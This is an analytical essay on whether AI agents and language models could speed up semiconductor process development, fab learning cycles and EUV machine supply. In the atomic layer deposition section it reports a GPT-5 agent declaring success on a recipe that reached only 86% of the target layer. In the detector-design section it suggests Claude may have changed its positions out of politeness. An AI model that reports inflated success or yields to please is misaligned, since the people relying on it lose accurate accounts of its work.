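Language models start with the general knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested how much this knowledge helps them in atomic layer deposition, which chipmakers use to make very thin films. A machine exposes the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts with the surface until no free sites remain, so every cycle adds the same thickness even if the gas keeps flowing. An engineer has to find doses just long enough to fill the surface, because longer ones waste time.

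The tests used a simulated reactor. In its simplest version, the thickness added per cycle, as a share of the maximum, is

(1 − *e*^(−*k*₁*t*₁)) × (1 − *e*^(−*k*₂*t*₂)) / (1 − *e*^(−(*k*₁*t*₁ + *k*₂*t*₂)))

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the lengths of the two doses and *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how fast the gases react. For a process with *k*₁ = 5 and *k*₂ = 4 per second, doses of 0.2 seconds give 42% of the full layer and doses of one second give 98%.

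The agents, built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, didn't know the values of *k* and had to request experiments. Each model tuned five processes from two starting points, ten times each. The agent reported success in all but one of the 200 runs, and the doses it chose typically produced within 2% of the full layer. Most runs needed 10 to 15 experiments or fewer, about as many as human experts use. A statistical method that Yanguas-Gil had tested earlier needed nearly ten times as many, although it was also tuning the pauses between doses. Hints helped here too. With no starting point, o3 needed 21 experiments on average for one process. A single hint, such as that one gas evaporates poorly, cut this to between 13 and 16.

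The agents' main weakness was stopping too early. On a slow process with a misleadingly short starting dose, GPT-5 settled on doses that gave only 86% of the full layer on average, yet still reported success. In 3 out of 10 runs on one process, the agent ended by recommending something it had never tried.

The agents did worse when the process had a hidden fault. In some runs Yanguas-Gil added a background reaction that keeps the film growing for as long as the gas flows. The o3 agent noticed the fault in only 3 of 10 runs when the extra growth was 0.3 nm a minute, and in about half of the runs when it was up to twice as fast. At 0.3 nm a minute, a one-second dose adds about 5% to a normal layer, which looks very much like a surface that isn't quite full yet. A 15-second dose adds about 75%. The agents that tried long doses mostly found the fault. Most of the others missed it because, although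 they reasoned sensibly about their measurements, the measurements they had chosen couldn't reveal it.

These agents could draw on everything published about real processes. Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* by inventing the chemicals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled a simulated reactor and had to work out what the gases did using only a pressure gauge and a sensitive balance that weighed the film. Each version of the task had three runs.

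In an easy version with two gases, all three runs found the self-limiting reaction. In a harder version, one of the gases hardly evaporated and reacted slowly, so the agent had to heat its supply from 300 K to 550 K and let it flow for at least 40 seconds. All three runs got stuck. The agents saw a little growth with short doses and described that as the whole chemistry. Allowing two hours for experiments instead of one made no difference. The researchers then added a rule of thumb that a single layer of material usually weighs between 10 and 50 billionths of a gram per square centimetre. With this rule, one run found the right answer, one stayed stuck, and one heated the reactor until the gas decomposed and then misinterpreted the result.

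A researcher who knew that figure would see at once that the film was much too light and that most of the surface must still be empty. Gemini's training data very likely included such figures, but Gemini didn't apply them until somebody brought them up. This gap is encouraging for an AI developer because a short list of rules of thumb is easy to collect, although somebody would still have to know which ones to include.

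In the largest version, with four gases, the agents discovered a different part of the chemistry in each run. One agent mistook an etching gas for one used for cleaning. The researchers also had to add software that repeatedly prompted the agents to continue, because they tended to stop long before their time was up.

Three runs per task is very few, and all the models in both studies date from 2025. Newer models may well be more persistent, but they will still need to run experiments that could prove their first explanation wrong, and each one costs money on a real reactor.

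### Writing recipes for lithography

A newer experiment comes closer to the daily work of some engineers, who write the recipe that controls mask-correction software. The recipe contains a few dozen lines of general settings and up to tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns. Engineers add rules when they find a spot that prints badly, but a rule that fixes one spot can spoil another.

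In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The agent had process manuals, tools for examining the layout, and a file in which it recorded what each change had done and where that lesson might not apply. The researchers tested it on 20 small pieces of layout made with a free 45 nm design kit, with ten trials on each piece in a commercial lithography simulator. The table gives the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, averaged over ten pieces for each layer.

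| Method | Gate layer (nm) | First metal layer (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Best of six other agent designs | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve without lessons from earlier trials | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

Bayesian optimisation hardly helped, but it could only adjust settings the researchers had listed in advance, while the agents could also invent rules. Lam's game had a fixed list of 11 settings, so it couldn't test the ability to invent rules. Real process work often requires that ability, because engineers don't know beforehand which settings or rules will matter.

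The agent's own lessons account for only about a fifth of the improvement on the gate layer and less than a tenth on the metal layer. Since the other agent designs did much worse, the most likely explanation for the rest is the manuals, tools and guidance that Li and colleagues had prepared. If so, written know-how can greatly improve a modest model's results once somebody has organised it well.

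Li and colleagues also ran the system with six other models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. All six improved on the starting recipe, but each did worse on average than Qwen. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for some of the six, and may have adjusted the system to suit Qwen while building it, so these results aren't a useful ranking of the models.

The simulator both provided the problem and scored the answer, with no real wafers involved, so the agent never had to deal with a wafer that printed differently from the prediction. This is a large omission, because such surprises are one of the main reasons engineers add rules. Leading processes also tolerate much smaller errors than a 45 nm process does, and a worst error of nearly 16 nm would be far too large for them.

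### Recording experts at work

Settings and rules are easier to write down than the skills people use with their hands and eyes. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to capture these skills by recording experts. Their system, APEX, uses mixed-reality goggles, which overlay instructions on the wearer's view of the room. Experts wore the goggles in a cleanroom at Harvard while the system filmed what they saw and, in some cases, tracked their hands and eyes. The researchers matched each recording to a step in the written procedure.

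Novices then put on the goggles. AI agents built on Google's Gemini models compared the live video with the procedure and the recordings, identified the person's current step, displayed the next one and warned of mistakes. In one test, someone entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of the required 50 watts for 30 seconds, and the system warned them before the etching began.

Novices with only the manual often failed to finish a plasma etch or did its steps in the wrong order. In their first session, novices using APEX finished it in about the same time as an experienced user. The novices also tried spin-coating, which spreads a liquid into a thin film by spinning the wafer. Those with APEX got the thickness right on the first attempt, while those without it produced broken films or films far from the target thickness. Lin and colleagues think such guidance could cut training from months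 or years to hours.

The paper doesn't report how many novices took part. The thickness results rest on three measurements per wafer, which show how even a film is but not how reliably the training works. APEX recognised mistakes with 96% accuracy on average, but it was tested on only four kinds of mistake, which the researchers had picked from one etching procedure, with five trials each. The novices without APEX had only a manual, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the recordings. An ordinary training video, or an expert helping in person, might have worked just as well.

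Even so, the experiment suggests that much tacit skill is easy to capture on video. A recording would have shown the British laser builders the frame that kept one lead short, though not why the lead's length mattered.

APEX also helped develop a new process for making soft probes that record brain signals. Its agents recognised that coating a second layer of the soft plastic onto the first would dissolve the first, and proposed making the second layer separately and floating it into place. The loose film was too hard to handle, so the system suggested carrying it on a piece of silicone rubber, which worked. The finished probes recorded single neurons in a mouse. Human researchers worked on the process throughout, so it's hard to know how much to credit the AI. But revising a plan after seeing it fail on a real wafer is a large part of a process engineer's job, and none of the simulated tests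 included it.

These conditions are very different from those in a production fab. In a university cleanroom, people load the wafers and set the machines by hand, tasks that production fabs automate, and the probes are a few micrometres thick. Guiding a new technician through the repair of an etching machine would be a test closer to production work. Goggles would help much less with finding out why wafers fail, because a technician wearing them can't see that step 50 caused a defect at step 350.

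### What nobody publishes

*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) gives an unusually specific account of the knowledge a well-read AI lacks. Charles Young, a physicist at the American laboratory SLAC, describes designing a detector for a future particle collider with Claude. The task raises a difficulty similar to that of designing a chip, because each part of a detector limits the others and few people have ever built one. Claude proposed a complete design, Young questioned it part by part, and Claude revised its position on six major points.

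Claude had chosen a detector filled with liquefied gas, a type that has worked well in an existing experiment, to measure the energy of electrons and photons. Young asked how thick the cold container around it would be. It would have been thick enough to spoil the measurement, so Claude switched to crystals. Claude had also picked an advanced gas detector for muons where simple plastic bars would work and be far easier to run.

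Young attributes such choices partly to the literature. Researchers write many papers about new technologies and few about old ones that work, so a model trained on papers gets a distorted picture. Much of what experienced builders know, including failures during commissioning and awkward calibrations, never gets published. Young writes that the AI resembles "an unusually well-read but inexperienced newcomer". Young also noticed that Claude often had the relevant fact but didn't connect it to the problem. When asked why electrons spread out so little in argon gas, it left out a well-known effect, but explained it correctly once Young named it. The rule of thumb about the weight of a layer seems to be a similar case.

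This is one physicist's experience with one model, which couldn't search the web. Nobody has simulated either design, so the revised one hasn't been shown to be better. Claude also rarely defended its choices when challenged, and it may have made some changes out of politeness. But the literature is biased, and the bias is probably worse for chips, since chipmakers keep their successes secret as well as their failures.

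*SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) shows how little data an outsider has to work with. In 48 seconds, its system turns an inspection image of a wafer into a report on what went wrong, a task that can take an engineer several hours. Kaushik trained and tested the system on 930 images, of which 612 came from public collections and 318 were drawn by a program. The drawn images represent scratches, particle contamination and edge cracks, which Kaushik counts among the most common faults in production. The public images came without any explanation of the cause, so a language model wrote the explanations, and Kaushik, who has seven years' experience in the industry, checked that they were plausible.

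The system put 92% of 140 test images in the right category. But a failure report is useful only if it names the true cause, and the test couldn't check this because nobody had recorded the causes for these images. A large chipmaker presumably has an archive of real failures with causes that its engineers confirmed, and building the same system there would be a different project mainly because of that data.

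Even data from inside a fab goes out of date. Banad and Sharif (2026), in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, point out that the measurements shift whenever a fab changes a supplier, a worn part or a machine. Some companies generate artificial images of defects because they have too few real ones. A system trained on these images may score better on a benchmark and then fail in production, because the real defects have changed and the artificial ones haven't. Banad and Sharif argue this without a new experiment, but it fits what is known about drifting processes. An AI developer who got a single copy of a chipmaker's archive could learn a lot about the process as it was when the copy was made, but would need a continuing connection to the fab to run the current process.

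### Simulating the process

A good enough simulation could make up for much of the missing experience. In Lam's game, each simulated recipe took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, so the 35,000 random recipes that the researchers used to estimate the odds took at most about 93,000 core-hours. Renting that much computing costs a few thousand dollars, and a search of that size would find about one winning recipe at the game's odds. If Lam could trust its simulator completely, random guessing on a computer would be far cheaper than relying on its best engineer.

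The simulator is accurate enough to compare players in a game, but it can't guarantee a hole whose width must be right to within a few nanometres, because its engineers adjusted it only to the point where it "qualitatively reproduces" the results of real experiments. Kanarik and colleagues argue that close to the target, the settings affect one another in such complicated ways that any model will need new measurements from that region. They expect this shortage of relevant data to persist, even with better algorithms. That seems right for statistical models, but a model built on physics might need fewer measurements if people had already identified every reaction that matters.

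When they have, simulation can be very effective. According to Semiconductor Engineering, engineers at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron found a ring of watermarks on cleaned wafers, with none at the centre or the edge. They suspected that the drying alcohol was absorbing water from the air. To test this, they wrote two linked equations for the water in a droplet a tenth of a millimetre wide. Watermarks needed both humid air and slow evaporation. Dry air blew onto the centre, and droplets at the edge evaporated almost immediately, so only the ring between met both conditions. The engineers changed the airflow and the watermarks disappeared.

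An AI could do this sort of diagnosis well. The physics was familiar, the model was small, and the hard part was thinking of the explanation. An AI could propose a hundred explanations and test them all on the model overnight, and only the best few would need to be tested on a wafer. It is unclear how many of a fab's problems are like this one. The Samsung engineer's objection, that nobody can simulate a type of defect they don't yet know exists, applies to the rest.

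According to Banad and Sharif, AI that generates recipes or mask patterns learns what past designs looked like but not the physics that made them work. It can therefore propose patterns too fine to print, or steps that the fab's machines can't carry out. The usual remedy is to check each proposal in a simulator and discard the failures. If only 1% pass, each usable proposal takes 100 simulations on average, and the generator doesn't improve. Banad and Sharif would rather build the simulator into the generator, so that physics constrains each proposal as it is produced, or restrict the output to designs that can't break the rules. Either method should save a lot of computing, but wouldn't correct errors in the simulator. Banad and Sharif agree that every new recipe would still need to be proven on real equipment.

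### Laboratories that run their own experiments

The alternative to better simulation is faster real experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots prepare and measure samples, and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture that produced hydrogen from water about six times as fast as its starting mixtures. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists objected that it had misidentified many of them, so its robots may have been better at making samples than its software was at identifying them.

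Deposition looks like a good candidate for this approach because a sensor can weigh the film as it grows. Yanguas-Gil's laboratory has already connected AI agents to a real reactor and found that an agent takes only a few seconds to choose the next experiment. Werbrouck and colleagues made their simulated reactor accept the same recipe files as the real ones in their laboratory, so that an agent could later move from the simulator to a real reactor. But the successes and failures described above all come from the simulators, and a real reactor will have faults that the simulators don't include.

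The winning engineer in Lam's game tried 84 recipes, which would take about a day at the Liverpool robot's pace of 86 experiments a day. Etching experiments are slower in practice, because somebody has to cut the wafer and examine the holes under an electron microscope. But nothing obvious prevents a company from automating that work for a single process step. Testing for faults that show up only in a finished chip could still take months.

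### Choosing the next experiment

When experiments are slow, the most valuable skill is choosing them well, and AI has recently overtaken human experts at this in at least one field. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the skill in AI research itself in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts and the AI models described each experiment to a separate coding agent and then interpreted its report. The agent was the same for everyone and wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours.

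The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's advantage has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

The result is directly relevant to the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments, because it measures how many experiments better thinking saves. TSMC needs one to two years to ramp up a new fab. If learning cycles took up all of that time, and an AI saved the same share of them as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the ramp would take five to ten months.

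There are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies to wafer processing. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. A learning cycle in a fab can last months, and its result may be ambiguous because a machine drifted halfway through. Models are also trained on a huge public literature on machine learning, much of it with code, and no comparable literature exists on fab processes. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers, but they could draw on very good knowledge of what usually works.

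TasteVal also measures only part of an engineer's judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but they tested only the last two. Picking the right problem matters a great deal when a new process has dozens of faults. The models have also improved much faster at matching an expert's result efficiently than at surpassing it. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Copying an existing process mostly requires matching experts, while developing a new node also requires surpassing them.

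These doubts mean that a test in another field can't show how much AI would help in choosing wafer runs, not that AI would choose them badly. Lam's game would give a better idea at almost no cost, because it needs no wafers and already has a human score to beat. A current language model could play it using what it has read about plasma.

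## How much time physical testing and equipment take

An AI would have to wait for experimental results even if it chose its experiments perfectly and knew every trade secret of TSMC, ASML and all their suppliers. Wafers would still take months to pass through a fab, reliability tests would take weeks, and ASML would have a limited number of EUV machines to sell.

### Three months or more for a wafer

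A wafer spends about 12 weeks in a fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes, according to a 2021 account by the Semiconductor Industry Association that Wang cites. The trade news site EMSNow gives the same figures and adds about six weeks for assembling and testing the chips, which ECIA, a trade association, puts at four to eight weeks. Before TSMC launched its 3 nm process, SemiAnalysis put the time in the fab at about three months for 5 nm and much longer for 3 nm, partly because each 3 nm wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures.

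TSMC doesn't publish current cycle times, but its accounts allow a very rough check. By Little's law, the average time items spend in a system equals the number inside divided by the number that leave each day. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports 87 days of inventory, up seven from the previous quarter, mainly because TSMC was starting up 2 nm production. That figure mixes old processes with new ones and includes more than unfinished wafers. Still, nothing in it indicates that cycle times have fallen far below the 2021 figures.

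Wafers spend much of this time waiting for machines. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the processing time, where *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. When the machine is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the processing time, and at 95% it is 19 times. Real fabs schedule wafers much better than this, but they also run close to full capacity. SIA (2022), a fact sheet from the Semiconductor Industry Association, reports that fabs used over 95% of their capacity during the chip shortage.

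A small improvement in a crowded fab can therefore save a lot of time. Wang cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of some fab equipment by 3% to 5%. In the simple model, if a machine is busy 95% of the time, making it 5% faster cuts its queue by about half, as long as the fab doesn't start more wafers. But demand is so high now that a fab would probably use the extra capacity to make more chips, and the queue would come back. Wang also points out that a faster machine helps only if wafers were waiting for it.

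### From a working test chip to volume production

TSMC's next full node, A14, shows roughly how long the later stages take. By July 2026, TSMC had reached a yield of nearly 90% on a 256-megabit memory test chip. It plans to begin risk production in 2027, when customers order early chips before the process is fully proven, and volume production in 2028. On this schedule, at least 17 months will pass between the test chip result and volume production.

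Engineers like to start with memory because it repeats one small circuit millions of times, so they can locate a fault from the address of the failed cell. But a good yield on a small memory chip doesn't guarantee a good yield on a large processor. If 90% of the small chips work, then with the same density of faults and no spare circuits, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of chips ten times the size would work.

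Production volume then grows slowly. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in volume at the end of 2025, but they brought in only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% for 3 nm chips. Part of the lag is cycle time, since a wafer started in January may not leave the fab until April or May.

Chipmakers also need to know that chips will last. In the usual test, which the standards body JEDEC sets out in its JESD47 standard, a company runs 231 chips from three batches at 125 °C or more for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If none fails, the company can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would. The heat makes the chips age faster, by a factor of

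exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy that the ageing process needs to get going. With a commonly assumed *E* of 0.7 electronvolts and normal use at 55 °C, the factor is about 78, so six weeks of testing stand in for nearly nine years of use. A company that tested 10,000 chips would get better statistics, but it would still have to wait six weeks.

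TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. New nodes arrive every two to three years, so the company always has two or three in progress. If an AI cut that time from six years to three and TSMC still started new nodes at today's rate, every node would arrive three years earlier but the gaps between them would stay the same. Progress would be permanently faster only if TSMC also started nodes more often, and each new node depends partly on what engineers learned from the previous one.

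### Speeding up a learning cycle

Suppose, for illustration, that a new process needs six consecutive learning cycles, each taking three months of wafer processing and one month of analysis. The table shows how much time different improvements would save.

| Improvement | Months per cycle | Cycles | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| Instant analysis | 3 | 6 | 18 | 1.33 |
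| Processing time halved, analysis unchanged | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Instant analysis and half as many cycles | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2.67 |
| All three | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.33 |

Making analysis alone instant would make this cycle only 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75), because analysis takes up a quarter of it. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which also underlies the earlier formula for office and physical work. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer doesn't speed up the work that has to happen in sequence.

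Needing fewer cycles helps more, because it cuts the physical work as well as the analysis and multiplies the AI's other gains. Judging by TasteVal, halving the number of cycles is not an outlandish assumption, though TasteVal tested AI research rather than work in a fab.

Engineers start new batches of wafers before earlier ones are finished. EMSNow estimates that perfecting a process and raising its yield takes around 24 weeks, which is only enough time for one or two full passes through an advanced fab. If that figure is roughly right, engineers must learn a great deal from overlapping batches and from tests done before a batch is finished.

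Wang applies the same kind of formula to a whole chip project, from specification to a finished and qualified chip. In Wang's hypothetical example, design takes 15% of the time, checking the design 35%, integration and physical checks 20%, manufacturing 20% and testing the finished silicon 10%. Wang then assumes how much AI would speed up each stage and adds 3% for extra paperwork and oversight. The whole project becomes 1.16 times as fast in the cautious case, 1.47 times in the middle one and 2.0 times in the most optimistic. Even if everything before manufacturing took no time and the rest stayed the same, the project would be only about three times as fast.

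People who know chip design give similar estimates. In interviews reported in Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), they thought that a narrow AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as a human might make hardware progress two to four times as fast for a year. By Amdahl's law, that implies design takes about half to three-quarters of the time, a range that includes the 70% total for Wang's first three stages.

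The same interviewees thought that a perfect design for an AI chip might deliver 10 to 100 times as much computation per dollar, which over two years would make progress 4 to 14 times as fast. This exceeds the limit above because the AI would produce a much better design as well as work faster. A gain of this kind could happen only once, because nobody can improve on a perfect design.

Shibo Chen, an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, is more optimistic. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026) thinks development could plausibly fall to a third of today's time, with many projects taking six to nine months. Those times are right at the limit in Wang's example, so they would require either almost instant design work or faster manufacturing. Chen gives no data, but reports that design problems that used to take weeks now often take days,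 and that the turnaround for test chips is starting to move from months towards days. That shift is hard to believe for a complete wafer on an advanced process, which takes months in the fab alone. It is more plausible if engineers are replacing some full runs with smaller and cheaper tests.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Fabs already have several ways to get results sooner, and each has its own blind spots.

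Engineers can give a batch priority, so that every machine takes it next. If wafers spend two-thirds of their time waiting, a batch that never waited would finish in four weeks instead of 12. Other wafers then wait longer, and sometimes a machine stands idle until the priority batch arrives, so a fab can do this for only a few batches at a time. A batch that never waits also can't reveal faults that waiting causes. For example, freshly cleaned silicon slowly grows a thin oxide in air, so a recipe that works on a priority batch may fail on ordinary wafers that wait half a day between steps.

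Partial runs save more time. A fab can test whether a new wiring recipe leaves gaps by building the wiring on blank wafers, without the transistors. This may take days or weeks. It can also keep a stock of half-finished wafers and test changes to the later steps on those, but it has to make the stock in advance, and the stock goes out of date when the earlier steps change. Neither method will show that a change at step 50 ruins something at step 350 unless the run includes both steps.

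A fab can also test many variants at once, because a batch usually has 25 wafers. Testing every combination of 15 settings with two values each would take 32,768 wafers, but a well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate the separate effect of every setting. This works because each comparison uses all 16 wafers, eight with each value. But with only 16 wafers, engineers can't tell the effect of one setting from the joint effects of others. With 15 settings, there are 105 pairs that might interact, and interactions are what make chipmaking difficult. An AI could design better follow-up tests than most people would, but it would have to wait for the first results.

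Running more wafers makes it easier to find rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one wafer in 1,000, a fab needs to run about 3,000 wafers. A fab that makes 1,000 wafers a day can do that in three days, whereas a small development line might need months. This is one reason some faults appear only after volume production begins, and better analysis can't do much to reveal them sooner.

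More sensors would let engineers find some faults before the wafer is finished. If faults arose at random points in a 12-week process and sensors caught every one immediately, engineers would find them six weeks into the process on average. But measuring takes time, inspection machines are expensive, and some measurements require cutting up the wafer. Sensors also miss faults that don't show up in anything engineers thought to measure, and a film that looks fine at step 50 may cause trouble only because of later steps.

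Finally, a company can make the tests harsher. By the formula for ageing, a reliability test at 150 °C needs only about 300 hours to match 1,000 hours at 125 °C, which would save about a month. But the formula works only if engineers know the activation energy, *E*, of the ageing process. If *E* is 0.3 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the standard test covers about nine months of use instead of nine years, because heat speeds that process up much less. The hotter test might also destroy chips in ways that would never happen in a data centre. A new material may well age in a way that nobody has measured, in which case the company has little choice but to run a longer test.

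All of these methods give the fab faster answers to narrower questions. An AI that knew which questions mattered could use quick tests for most of its work and save full runs for the end. It would still need some full runs, because most of the faults that quick tests miss come from interactions between steps or from producing at volume.

### Whether practice or analysis brings down costs

Past improvements in chip factories also offer evidence of how much AI could help. Production costs generally fall as factories gain experience, an effect economists call learning by doing. If the gains come from the practice itself, an AI could speed up learning mainly by getting the fab to make more wafers, but it could help much more directly if they come from engineers' analysis.

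*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, and found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output (everything made so far). A tenfold increase therefore roughly halved costs. At a steady rate of production, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so costs fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

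Companies learned three times as much from making one more chip themselves as from another company making one more. But the other companies together made far more chips, and at that ratio, a company with less than a quarter of the world's output would have learned more in total from everyone else's production than from its own. Some know-how evidently reaches other companies through suppliers, job changes or products that rivals take apart.

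Experience with one generation of chips did little to lower costs in the next. An AI with all of today's know-how would therefore still have most of the learning for the next node ahead of it, and a newcomer who had missed the previous generation would be less far behind than one might expect. The conclusion about newcomers is less certain, because all of these companies were already making memory chips and knew how to run a fab and develop a process, which an outsider might not.

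A learning curve of this kind doesn't show why costs fall. Engineers spend more time on a process as output builds up, so costs would follow much the same curve whether practice or engineering lowered them. Hatch and Mowery (1998) tried to separate the two in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* and concluded that yields rose because of deliberate work to improve them, not as a by-product of volume.

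This is probably the best historical evidence that AI could speed up learning in a fab, since much of that deliberate work is analysis. Hatch and Mowery also found that introducing a new process slowed improvement in the existing ones, because it drew scarce engineers away to deal with its problems. If a company could run as many copies of an AI engineer as it needed, it could fully staff both the new process and the old ones.

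The study also found that some knowledge was lost when a process moved from development to manufacturing, and that companies did better when the two sites were close together and used the same equipment. That fits Intel's experience with Copy Exactly. It also means that an AI's understanding of one fab wouldn't transfer perfectly to another, even if the AI remembered everything. The study shows that production without analysis achieved little, but not that analysis could have replaced production, since even deliberate engineering needs wafers to work on.

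More recent evidence is limited. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that yields on TSMC's 2 nm process have risen faster than they did at 3 nm, even though 2 nm uses a new, more complicated transistor. Better analysis could explain this, but TSMC is also starting up five 2 nm fabs in 2026, which gives its engineers far more wafers to learn from. The comparison doesn't show which of the two matters more.

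### New fabs and EUV machines

Learning cycles limit how soon chips get better. How soon there are more of them depends more on buildings and machines.

A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to SIA, and TSMC allows two to three years for its own. But a company can build several at once. TSMC is building 13 fabs in Taiwan, some of them for advanced packaging, and in July 2026 it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona.

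EUV machines are harder to get. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of which were the newer High-NA type, which prints finer details. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity for the standard type at around 65. The Samsung engineer's mistaken figure of 65 a quarter may come from confusing EUV machines with lithography machines of all kinds. ASML (2025) reports selling 67 and 66 lithography machines in two successive quarters.

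ASML plans to raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines a year, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. In March 2026 Dylan Patel expected a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, so ASML may reach that about two years early. Orders from chipmakers seem to have prompted the expansion, which supports the idea that ASML was holding back partly because it doubted the demand.

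Capacity is also growing faster than the number of machines. Most of the standard EUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 can print 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. At those speeds, 110 new machines would do the work of about 150 old ones. ASML also upgrades machines that are already in fabs, and sales of upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. An AI might well help most with upgrades at first, since better software and control can get more wafers out of existing machines.

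Even so, ASML warned in October 2026 that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). TSMC had said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its own expansion, because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. Both could be right if TSMC gets the machines it ordered early and other chipmakers get fewer than they need. An AI developer that wanted its own fab would have to wait behind TSMC for machines, however much it knew about making chips.

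Before the launch of 3 nm, SemiAnalysis estimated that ten EUV machines would support about 15,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the 65 machines ASML can make in 2026 would add just under 100,000 wafers a month if they all went to 3 nm, or somewhat more with the faster model.

Assembling each machine faster would not by itself produce many more machines. According to the Samsung engineer, assembly takes four to five months, so at 65 machines a year ASML has about 24 under construction at any time. At 110 a year it would have about 41. ASML can reach that rate with more space, people and parts. The parts, which come from thousands of suppliers, are the hardest to get. An AI could help plan the expansion, and ASML already uses AI to work out the best order for its production steps.

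The shortage of EUV machines is partly a shortage of know-how, such as Zeiss's skill at polishing mirrors. But even if Zeiss published everything it knows, other companies would need a few years to start making mirrors, too late for the machines chipmakers need next year. The Samsung engineer would count a jump to more than 200 machines a year as evidence that AI had broken the bottleneck only if it happened within two years. If ASML kept growing by 30% a year after 2028, it would pass 200 in 2031, well after that period.
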